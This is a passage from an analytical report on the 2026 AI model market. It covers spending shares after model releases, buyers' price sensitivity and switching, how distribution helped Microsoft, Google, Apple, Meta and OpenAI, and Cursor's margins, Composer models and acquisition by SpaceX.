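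Databricks also tracks each model's share of spending, which it calculates from list prices rather than actual bills. If closed models cost its customers eight to ten times as much per token as open-weight ones, as on OpenRouter, the open-weight models' 30.9% share of tokens would be about 4–5% of spending, close to Menlo's estimate.

### Where the money went after new releases

Anthropic's Fable 5 did not take over the market in the summer of 2026, as it should have if buyers simply wanted the best model. Tunguz, citing Ramp's data, reports that a month after launch Fable accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Ramp called this adoption mediocre. Fable did better on Vercel's gateway, where it reached 13.2% of all spending in July, second only to the cheaper Opus 4.8.

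OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did much better. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it needed only a third as many for coding tasks. A coding task therefore cost about the same, and the results were slightly better. Astra matched Fable 5 on coding at less than half the cost per task. It scored five points below Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' general index, although 字母AI described the two as tied.

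Astra was therefore close enough to the best model on sale, at a much lower cost. OpenAI overtook Anthropic in customer spending on OpenRouter for the first time in about two and a half years, according to PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic*, a Russian report. 字母AI, citing figures from the tracking site 06.ai, reports that Astra alone had 23.9% of estimated spending there about two weeks after its release.

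Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which nearly matches Fable 5.1 and costs less, did even better, with 33.4% of estimated spending on OpenRouter in its fourth week. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, had only 5.9% in the week to 3 December. It scored no higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, and lower than Fable 5.2. Early users complained about it, and Google had meanwhile started competing again with cheap frontier models.

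| Model | When measured | Share of estimated spending on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About two weeks after release | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fourth week after release | 33.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About two weeks after release | 5.9% |

Tunguz had predicted in August that each new state-of-the-art release would shift less market share than the one before. GPT-6.2 Astra fit that pattern, but Opus 5.5 didn't. Three releases are too few to settle the question, though the two that succeeded each offered a clear gain over what buyers could already get for the same money, and the one that failed did not.

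Payments on Ramp moved in the same direction. In November, spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% from the month before and spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%, while total spending rose only 0.6%. Kharazian attributes part of the slowdown to Thanksgiving, but a holiday should have affected both companies. A developer's sales can evidently fall within weeks when its new model disappoints.

### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

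Economists measure buyers' sensitivity to price by elasticity, the percentage change in the amount sold when the price changes by 1%. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and a16z, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. It concluded that closed developers "retain pricing power" for critical work. That may be right, but the comparison leaves out quality. Better models usually cost more and also attract more users, which can make buyers look indifferent to price when they are not.

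Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so quality is the same while the price varies by host and by day. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means a host that lowers its price by 10% would process about 12% more tokens and earn about 1% more revenue. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to −1.5.

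This response is surprisingly weak, because in theory buyers of an identical product should all go to the cheapest seller. But Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charged widely different prices for the same open-weight model. Some hosts respond faster or are more reliable, and customers may take time to notice a lower price. The response may also be partly automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose the host based partly on price.

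The estimate doesn't show how many buyers would leave Claude for an open-weight model if the price gap widened, because prices of closed models change too rarely for this method to work. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025 open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, after adjusting for differences such as the age of the model. Closed models still had about 75% of tokens on OpenRouter. Either the closed models were better in ways that benchmarks didn't measure, or customers distrusted open ones because of privacy concerns, weaker support or unfamiliar brands.

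Both explanations are plausible, since open models do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private. But less than a year later, closed models had only 22% of tokens on the same marketplace, so whatever had kept customers with closed models no longer did so for most tokens.

Demand for capability also varies with the work. Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an Artificial Analysis index on which the best model scored above 0.7. In late 2025, the average model in use scored 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Ninety percent of all tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work, so people don't always buy expensive models for serious work.

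Buyers used falling prices to get better models. The median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price of an input token stayed near $1 per million. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the 2026 journal version's conclusion that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall." This supports the view that requirements rise, although the typical buyer still used models far from the frontier.

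### How easily do buyers switch?

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Demirer and colleagues saw little change in the use of rival models. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, grew quickly without an obvious loss for any competitor. Fradkin, one of the team, takes this as a sign of horizontal differentiation in an earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), meaning buyers prefer different models even at the same price. If so, a developer can charge a premium without always having the highest score.

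In one of Fradkin's examples, programmers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Sonnet cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Sonnet may have been better at real work, or the coding tools may have suited it better. The comparison is somewhat skewed against Gemini, because Google limited how much people could use the free early version that Fradkin observed.

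These case studies cover only a few weeks around each launch. Zhang and colleagues found that, over longer periods, frontier models lose market share mostly to rivals' newer models. Customers may adopt a developer's upgrade immediately and consider other developers' models later.

Many companies now have several suppliers, but they may still do most of their work with one model. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer reports that the share of large companies using three or more families of models has risen from 68% to 81% (Messer, 2026, *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*). Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft's data on its cloud customers that about half of firms used more than one model in a month by mid-2025. Most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others.

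Export controls took Fable 5, the most capable model, off the market for three weeks in June 2026, forcing its customers to switch. Soon after it returned, Vercel's customers were using it almost exactly as much as before, but most of that usage came from different teams. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it.

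## Can distribution make up for a weaker model?

Distribution can make up for a weaker model when the product already does its job and the better alternative takes money or effort to obtain. Distribution does little for a product that doesn't work. Google's Gemini app kept growing quickly in 2026 while Google's models trailed. But Microsoft offered Copilot to hundreds of millions of office workers for more than two years before even 5% of them had a paid licence.

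### How existing reach helps a product

Many people use whatever comes with their device, so being the default is valuable. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case. Defaults can also affect what customers pay. Microsoft planned to start charging small businesses for extra Copilot use from 1 December, up to 4,000 credits per user per month unless somebody changed the limit (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

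Bundling means selling several products for one price. Suppose a company's office software comes with an assistant worth $25 a month per employee, and a rival's assistant is worth $35 but costs $20. The company has already paid for the bundle, so the rival's assistant would add $10 of value for $20. It would have to be worth more than $45 for the company to buy it. But if the bundled assistant were useless, the rival's would only have to be worth more than $20.

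Stored history and permissions are the one form of distribution that can improve the answers themselves, because an assistant inside an email program can already read the messages and files its user has permission to see. An outside product needs the company to grant that access first. In April 2026, Microsoft told investors that its store of company information worked as a "flywheel", growing as customers used more AI and making each agent more effective.

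Large companies review a new supplier's security and contract terms before staff may use its software, and the review can take months. Adding a product from a supplier they already use is often quicker. Habit matters more for individuals, who tend to keep using the same app unless they become dissatisfied with it.

A weaker product can therefore keep its customers if it is above its capability threshold and the better product's advantage is worth less than the cost of switching. Even a company with very wide reach can fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

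### Microsoft had strong models and a weak product

Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, had 470 million paid business seats in October 2026 (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside those programs, went on general sale to large companies in November 2023 at $30 per user per month on top of the ordinary subscription. It used OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available.

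Few customers bought Copilot at first. When Microsoft first published a figure, in January 2026, Copilot had 15 million paid seats, or 3.3% of all paid commercial Microsoft 365 seats (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats*, 2026). It had 20 million a quarter later and 30 million by July, about 7% of the total (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Many customers were getting discounts of 20–40%. At full price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. If every customer got a discount in that range, the seats would bring in $6.5–8.6 billion, or 2–3% of Microsoft's annual revenue.

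Some companies also paid for seats that their staff rarely used. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* reports that only 20–30% of paid seats were active in a given week, citing an internal memo by Copilot's head, Jacob Andreou. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* gives the same range but attributes it to surveys of companies. In July, Microsoft (2026) said that average weekly engagement with Copilot matched Outlook and Teams. The 20–30% figure and Microsoft's statement could both be true if a minority of licence holders used Copilot heavily.

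Poor integration is a more likely cause of this slow start than the model, because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's best. In December 2025, Nadella wrote to engineering managers that Copilot's connections to Gmail and Outlook "don't really work for the most part", according to the newsletter Memorandum, which cites The Information. An assistant that can't reliably find the right email is below the threshold for many office tasks, whichever model it uses. Andreou's memo said the product had to "earn the right to exist", according to IDM.

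Copilot's paid seats doubled in the first half of 2026, but in the same period Microsoft improved the product, added an agent called Cowork that carries out multi-step tasks, and began selling a bundle called E7, which combines Copilot with security and management software. Much of the growth came from very large purchases. Microsoft said that HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats and that NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, after a trial in which it saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. Employers make such purchases centrally, so these orders are weak evidence of how many employees would have chosen Copilot themselves.

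Usage figures from the autumn are more encouraging. Microsoft gave no new seat count in October, but Millward reports that daily users rose by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that revenue from business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 was 17% higher in July–September than a year earlier. Seats grew only about 5%, so revenue per seat rose about 11%. Copilot and other premium plans contributed to that increase.

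Microsoft has also stopped relying on one developer. Copilot uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and in October 90% of queries went through automatic routing. Microsoft said this made every model "substitutable". It also said its small MAI-Code-1-Flash model matched the quality of GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. That is Microsoft's own assessment, and it leaves out the less common tasks, which may be harder. But if it is right, a model well below the frontier can do much everyday spreadsheet work, and Microsoft can keep the saving as long as customers still think the whole product is worth the price.

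### Gemini kept growing while Google's models trailed

Google can offer Gemini to users of Android phones, the Chrome browser and Google Search. In October 2026 its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published enough figures to compare the app's growth with how Google's models rank against competitors.

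| Period between announcements | Increase in monthly users | Google's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | 450 to 650 million | Near the frontier, with a popular new image editor |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 650 to 750 million | Gemini 3 led many benchmarks from November |
| February to October 2026 | 750 million to 1 billion | Behind for much of the period |

In the last period the app gained about 83 million users a quarter, close to the 100 million it gained when Gemini 3 came out. 字母AI writes that Google had trailed at the frontier for quite some time before it released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. Alphabet announced that the app had reached a billion users 15 days later, so the new model had little time to affect that total.

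The fastest growth followed the image editor Nano Banana, which people used to alter their own photographs and share them widely. A feature people could see and enjoy apparently attracted more users than a lead on reasoning tests did. Google's reach may have helped the editor spread faster, but it can't by itself explain why growth sped up that summer, since Google already had Android and Search.

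Monthly users are a weak measure of habit, because someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who asks fifty a day. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 82 million daily users in February 2026 and ChatGPT had 440 million, more than five times as many, according to UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*.

Businesses that rent models behaved very differently from consumers. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of what companies spend on renting models directly fell from 21% to 9% in a year. A developer who rents a model usually compares several on the same task, and Google's ownership of Android doesn't affect the result. Google began gaining share on OpenRouter after it released another frontier model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s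 disappointing debut*).

Google's existing products also helped it earn money from AI that was not the best. Revenue from Search and related services rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was increasing the number of searches. The figures show that chatbots had not yet taken away Google's main source of income, but they don't separate what AI added from what Search would have earned anyway.

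### Apple bought a better model, and Meta had users without much loyalty

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of its Siri assistant that could search a user's messages and emails and act across several apps. It postponed those features in March 2025. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the first design had not reached the quality customers expected. Siri was therefore below the threshold for the job Apple had advertised, even though it was already on well over a billion phones.

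Apple's iPhone revenue still rose 23% in the last quarter of 2025, to about $85 billion, and the company counted more than 2.5 billion devices in use. Customers evidently cared more about cameras, screens and the apps they already had than about Siri, so we can't use iPhone sales to judge whether a later version of Siri is any good.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini, including the models for a more personal Siri. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation. The companies said Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and private servers, which lets Apple control how it handles users' data. They did not publish a price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. According to Bloomberg, the model would have 1.2 trillion parameters, eight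 times as many as the one Apple then ran on its servers.

If that figure is right, Apple pays Google about a twentieth as much for a leading model as Google paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. The payments aren't equivalent, because the search deal brings Google advertising revenue immediately. But Apple could have bought a model from several developers, while Google could get the default position only from Apple. The agreement supports the view that distribution is scarcer than good models. It also shows that even Apple didn't expect its distribution to make up for a model that couldn't do the job.

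More than 3.5 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day, and Meta put its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI had 1 billion monthly users. A month earlier Meta had released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. That user count included people who briefly used the assistant from a search box in an app they had opened for another reason.

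Far fewer people sought out Meta AI. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that the assistant's separate app had about 2.7 million daily users in October 2025, after a sharp rise. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers that autumn, 59% said they used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI. Meta had used its reach to attract a fifth of teenagers with a model well behind the best, so the assistant was probably adequate for simple questions, but it had not given most teenagers a reason to prefer it.

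Like Apple, Meta could afford this because its customers pay for something else. Its revenue, nearly all from advertising, rose 22% in 2025. In October 2026, Muse Wonder brought Meta level with the frontier. If people start using Meta AI much more often while Meta keeps it in the same places, the old model was limiting its use.

### ChatGPT's users stayed, but reach has earned less than expected

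When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no operating system or office suite through which to distribute it. ChatGPT attracted users because it could do things that no other widely available product could, and many of them got into the habit of using it. Its distribution is partly the result of that early lead in capability.

People kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI's models lost their lead. Anthropic's Fable models scored higher than OpenAI's for much of the second half of 2026, yet ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February to about 1.2 billion in December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that more than 100 million people now pay, about one for every twelve weekly users. In February OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, but that figure covered only consumers and the new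 one includes business subscriptions, so the number of paying consumers may have grown by much less than 100%.

ChatGPT always met the threshold for most of these users. Somebody who wants help with a letter or a recipe would notice little difference between ChatGPT and Fable, and switching would mean learning a new app and leaving old conversations behind. OpenAI's models were also never far from the best.

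A large audience earns money only if users pay or advertisers pay to reach them. 字母AI points out that a subscriber on a fixed monthly plan who uses ChatGPT twice as much costs OpenAI more to serve but pays nothing extra. OpenAI began showing advertisements in 2026, so the advertising revenue from its free users is a direct test of what a very large audience is worth.

ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue, or what a year at the current rate would bring in, reached $1 billion at the end of August. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies had complained days earlier that the ads weren't performing for them. The figure was $2 billion by late November. It rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

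The $3 billion figure is probably too high for a normal year because, as 字母AI explains, it extrapolates from revenue on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year. Even at that rate, ads would bring in only about $2.50 a year per weekly user, about 1% of what OpenAI earns from a subscriber paying $20 a month. Google's Search business earned about 84 times as much per day in the third quarter as ChatGPT's ads did on Cyber Monday.

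Advertising is still growing quickly, and Google had many years to build its tools for advertisers. A new ad business could reasonably take more than ten months to earn as much per user. But so far, ads provide about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, even using the Cyber Monday figure.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. A day after the announcement of 100 million paying users, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that user numbers would no longer be the company's most important measure and that they should favour work that brings in revenue soon, according to 字母AI. The disappointing GPT-6.2 had not driven users away in large numbers, but total revenue had been flat for two months. Anthropic, meanwhile, had about 40 million customers in total and earned roughly 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in the third quarter. (The two companies count customers and users differently.)

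### Where new companies beat established ones

The five companies sell very different products, so it helps to compare established and new suppliers within the same kind of work. Menlo Ventures divides business spending on AI applications between "AI-native" suppliers, which started with AI, and incumbents, which added it to existing products.

| Type of application | New companies' share | Incumbents' share |
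|---|---|---|
| Coding | 96% | 4% |
| Human resources | 32% | 68% |
| Data science | 12% | 88% |
| IT | 9% | 91% |

Incumbents gained share in the last three categories over the past year. But a simple count of categories would overstate their strength, because coding makes up $34 billion of the $77.3 billion that Menlo counts for all applications.

In coding, the companies with the best models took most of the revenue by selling the finished product themselves. The model developers' own coding agents had $24 billion of sales, or about 71% of the market, so Menlo must count most of these developers as new companies in its 96% figure. That leaves about $8.6 billion for all the other new companies and $1.4 billion for incumbents, so the 96% doesn't mean that small start-ups beat Microsoft.

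Distribution does little to make up for a weaker model in coding tools, because programmers can easily switch to a better one. Any agent can read a program's text files, and a programmer can install a second agent in minutes and try it on the same bug with the same tests. Switching is also worthwhile because models differ greatly on long coding tasks.

Human resources software is harder to replace. It holds salaries, contracts and performance reviews, and a company would need to reproduce the rules about who may see them before it could trust a new agent. Many requests are simple, such as how much holiday an employee has left, so a slightly better answer isn't worth moving the records. IT support is similar, because an agent needs permission to reset accounts and change devices. Menlo's figures are consistent with this explanation, although they don't show why each buyer made its choice.

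The balance between new companies and incumbents can also change as the technology does. In 2025, Menlo Ventures found that new companies took 63% of revenue from AI applications, up from 36% a year earlier, and wrote that "on paper, this shouldn't be happening" because incumbents had the data, sales teams and customers. Incumbents' gains in IT and human resources since then suggest that some were late to build adequate products and have begun to catch up.

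Okta, which manages employees' logins, is more favourable to incumbents. Using access data from more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026, it found that AI-native companies were growing fast but that established companies with AI features still held most of the business market. Okta measures which applications companies use, while Menlo measures what they spend on AI. When a company gets AI features in software it already owns, its use counts towards the incumbents' share but may add little to their AI revenue.

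### Was each weaker product below the threshold, or only behind?

Nobody has measured the threshold for these consumer and office products directly, so the last column below is a judgement based on what customers did and what the companies said.

| Product and period | Standing of the model | What happened | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, to early 2026 | Among the best | 3.3% of seats had paid licences | Product below the threshold for many tasks |
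| Gemini app, much of 2026 | Behind | Grew to 1 billion monthly users | Behind, but good enough for everyday use |
| Siri with personal data, 2024–25 | Far behind | Apple postponed it, and iPhone sales rose | Below the threshold |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Behind | 1 billion monthly users, few on its own app | Good enough for simple questions |
| ChatGPT, second half of 2026 | At or slightly behind the frontier | More users, but flat revenue in autumn | Good enough for most users, behind for some business work |

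Copilot sold poorly despite having a leading model and vast distribution, so the model alone doesn't explain success. The capability threshold applies to the whole product the user receives, including the model, the harness and the data. Neither Siri nor Copilot was good enough at using a person's own messages and files, but only Siri also needed a better model.

Another possible explanation for the growth of Gemini and ChatGPT is that more people were using AI of every kind. From February 2026 until late in the year, Gemini's monthly users and ChatGPT's weekly users each grew by about a third. Google's distribution may have helped Gemini keep pace while its models trailed, but there is no sign in these figures that Gemini was taking users from ChatGPT. If defaults were as powerful in AI as they have been in search, Google would probably have closed more of the gap in daily use.

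Distribution gave Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta time to improve their AI products. Office subscriptions, search ads and phones brought in revenue while those products were poor, and the companies still had their customers when better versions arrived. Copilot added as many paid seats in the first half of 2026 as it had in more than two years before that. Companies have much less time when customers can test an alternative in an afternoon. Microsoft reported that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users in July 2026 and that its revenue had risen more than 60% in a quarter, but by then most of the money in AI coding was going to model developers.

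## Can a company that rents its model keep its margins?

Companies that sell AI products expected higher gross margins in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because they were moving work to cheaper models. They will keep that gain only if competitors that also switch to cheaper models can't take their customers. Cursor, a popular AI coding editor, had billions of dollars in annualised revenue but for a time spent more on serving customers than those customers paid. Its margin turned positive after it made its own model by further training a Chinese open-weight model. A few months later, it sold itself to SpaceX, which develops models.

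### The accounts of an application company

Suppose a company charges $20 a month for its product and spends $10 of that on a rented model, for a gross margin of 50%. If a model at a tenth of the price can handle 60% of the use, switching that part to it cuts the cost of that part from $6 to $0.60. The rest still costs $4, so the gross margin rises to 77%.

| Situation | Price | Model cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
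|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model for everything | $20.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 50% |
| 60% of use moved to the cheap model | $20.00 | $4.60 | $15.40 | 77% |
| Rivals do the same and pass on the saving | $14.60 | $4.60 | $10.00 | 68% |
| Competition pushes the margin back to 50% | $9.20 | $4.60 | $4.60 | 50% |

In the third row, the company earns the same $10 per customer as at the start, although its margin is much higher. In the last row, it earns less than half as much, so cheaper models have left it worse off.

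Customers may also use the model more. Gartner (2026) predicts that the inference cost of each agentic workflow, a multi-step job done by an AI agent, will rise more than fivefold through 2028, because falling model prices encourage companies to build more complex products. If the $4.60 cost per customer rose fivefold to $23 and the price stayed at $20, the company would lose $3 on every customer. If it billed the additional use at cost, it would keep its gross profit of $15.40, but its gross margin would fall to 40%.

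With a fixed subscription, a few heavy users can also use up the profit from everyone else. If nine subscribers each cost $8 to serve and a tenth costs $150, the company spends $222 to earn $200.

### What companies reported in 2026

The investment firm ICONIQ surveys about 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. In ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), the average gross margin on those products was 45% in 2025, and executives expected 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. Conventional subscription software typically has gross margins of 70–80%.

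Margins were lower for application companies alone. Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like* (2026) reports that in ICONIQ's previous survey, from December 2025, their margins were 33% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, with 45% projected for 2026. In the same survey, companies that worked on both models and products reported margins of 53% (SaaStr). Having their own model may raise companies' margins, but those that can afford to work on models may also have had better margins to begin with.

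These figures come from the executives themselves, and those for 2026 and 2027 are projections. Accounting choices can also make them look better. The Information, in *The Nuances of Cursor’s Gross Margin*, reports that some start-ups record part of their inference spending as marketing, which raises the gross margin that investors look at but doesn't change the total loss.

SaaStr (2026) attributes the improvement in margins to cheaper inference, routing and growing revenue rather than pricing power. That makes the improvement less secure, because competitors can get cheaper inference and routing too. Companies have had more success making customers share the risk of heavy use. Of those that charge by consumption, 84% pass on at least some of the inference cost and 15% absorb all of it.

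Agents also make costs harder to predict. One company in the survey budgeted ten cents for each run of an internal workflow but paid more than $1.50, because its agents kept retrying and correcting themselves. A company selling that workflow for a fixed 50 cents would have expected a gross margin of 80% but lost more than a dollar on each run.

### Cursor's supplier became its competitor

Michael Truell and three fellow MIT students founded Anysphere in 2022 and launched its code editor, Cursor, in March 2023. Cursor improved on VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor, by letting programmers use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others within the editor. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.7 billion in spring 2026, according to The Information. By June 2026 it was about $4 billion (Amplifying, citing Forbes).

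Much of that money went to Anthropic. Cursor's purchases once made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited in 鲍奕龙's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of Cursor that draws on press reports. Before Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, its executives privately assured Cursor's managers that the agent was more of a research project than a major product. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

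A supplier that also sells the finished product can undercut its own customers, which economists call a margin squeeze. Suppose a month of coding uses $30 of tokens at list price and costs the model's developer $12 to run, in line with the gross margin of about 60% that Dylan Patel gave for Anthropic. The developer can sell a coding agent for $20 a month and make $8. An application company paying list price for the tokens would lose $10 if it matched that price, even if its editor were just as good.

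The developer can also choose to lose money for a while. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor estimated a $200 Claude Code subscription could use about $5,000 of computing power a month. That estimate comes from a competitor, and the average subscriber presumably uses far less. But Cursor had to compete for heavy users and pay for their tokens.

Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information, so it spent $1.23 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. The true cost may have been higher, because The Information also reports that Cursor counts some of its inference costs as marketing.

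Cursor's losses came mainly from individual programmers. The newsletter Newcomer reports that some of them paid a fixed subscription but used so much that Cursor had to pay Anthropic huge bills. Companies were better customers because they paid partly by use, and by March they provided about 60% of revenue. Some individual programmers had already left by then for rivals such as Claude Code (Çelebi, 2026).

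### How Cursor built a cheaper model

On 5 January 2026, Truell called an urgent company-wide meeting and said Cursor had to build its own models, according to 鲍奕龙. Cursor's early Composer models were well behind the best, but in March it released a much stronger one, Composer 2.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, after comparing several base models (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which keeps it fairly cheap to run.

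The team then continued Kimi's general training on a large collection of text, mostly code. After that it used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The tasks ran in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools the finished product would have. The model lost points for unnecessary work, especially on easy tasks, so it learned to answer simple requests quickly and use more tokens on difficult ones.

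Nadella had described much the same approach a few months earlier. Cursor knew what programmers ask for, and it could train the model inside the harness where they would use it.

The table shows selected scores from the technical report. Where there are two numbers, the second is the one that the model's developer published.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
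| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |

Cursor ran the tests behind the single and first numbers, except for Opus's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench, which comes from the benchmark's official leaderboard. Cursor also created CursorBench, using tasks from its engineers' coding sessions. These tasks typically involve changing 181 lines of code after a short, vague request, while SWE-bench Multilingual tasks involve changing only 7 to 10 lines and are described in detail. CursorBench may therefore be closer to real work, but it also favours a model that Cursor trained for this kind of work in this harness.

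The extra training helped more on some tests than on others. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 8.6 points higher than the result Cursor measured for Kimi, but only 0.7 points higher than the result Moonshot published. The technical report itself calls the two models' performance on that test similar. So the extra training probably added mostly skill at the particular work Cursor's customers do.

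Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6. But customers got a faster version by default, at three times that price, so the usual saving per token was 70%.

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2, and the model's origin came out only after Moonshot employees examined it. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called the omission "a miss". But Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor had access to Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

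Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. Cursor said it did more than 85% of the work for Composer 2.5, which followed in May and also used Kimi K2.5. These shares measure effort, and a small share can still be essential. Without Kimi, Cursor would have had to train a trillion-parameter model from scratch.

Independent tests of Composer 2.5 were encouraging. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives results from the coding agent index of Artificial Analysis:

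| Agent and model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, maximum reasoning | 67 | $4.14 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, very high reasoning | 65 | Not given |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5, fast version | 63 | $0.44 |

Composer also scored higher than either rival when the rival used a lower reasoning setting or ran in Cursor's harness. If we read the scores as success rates, Opus is worth its extra $3.70 per task only when a failure costs more than about $90. An hour of an engineer's time might cost that much, so many programmers could reasonably choose either model.

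Cursor soon raised Composer's price. The fast version of Composer 2.5 cost twice as much per token as the fast version of Composer 2, perhaps because a better model let Cursor charge more.

Cursor's gross margin had turned slightly positive by April. The research firm Sacra credits Composer and cheaper routing, and says Cursor made money on large companies but still lost money on individual programmers. To get from −23% to zero, Cursor had to cut its costs per dollar of revenue by about 19%. Moving a fifth of its model spending to a model at a tenth of the price would have nearly achieved that. The growing share of corporate customers probably helped too, so we can't credit Composer with the whole improvement.

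### Why Cursor sold itself to SpaceX

In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed his AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it didn't, it would pay Cursor $10 billion for their work together. The two companies signed a binding all-stock deal in June, days after SpaceX's record public offering (Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and completed it on 14 August.

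Cursor (2026) gave computing power as its reason, saying SpaceX's processors would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run. Cursor was already training new models from scratch, which takes far more computing power than adapting Kimi did. Its gross profit was close to zero, so it had to raise the money from investors or find a partner with spare processors. 鲍奕龙 reports that fundraising had repeatedly run into trouble, although The Decoder wrote in March that Cursor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion.

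SpaceX paid about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue even though Cursor made almost no gross profit, so it was evidently paying for something other than current earnings. Cursor had many corporate customers, a team that knew how to train coding models, and records of how programmers work with AI. Musk had said that recent versions of Grok improved considerably after training on a lot of Cursor's data. But the price is less informative than it looks, because SpaceX paid in its own newly listed shares.

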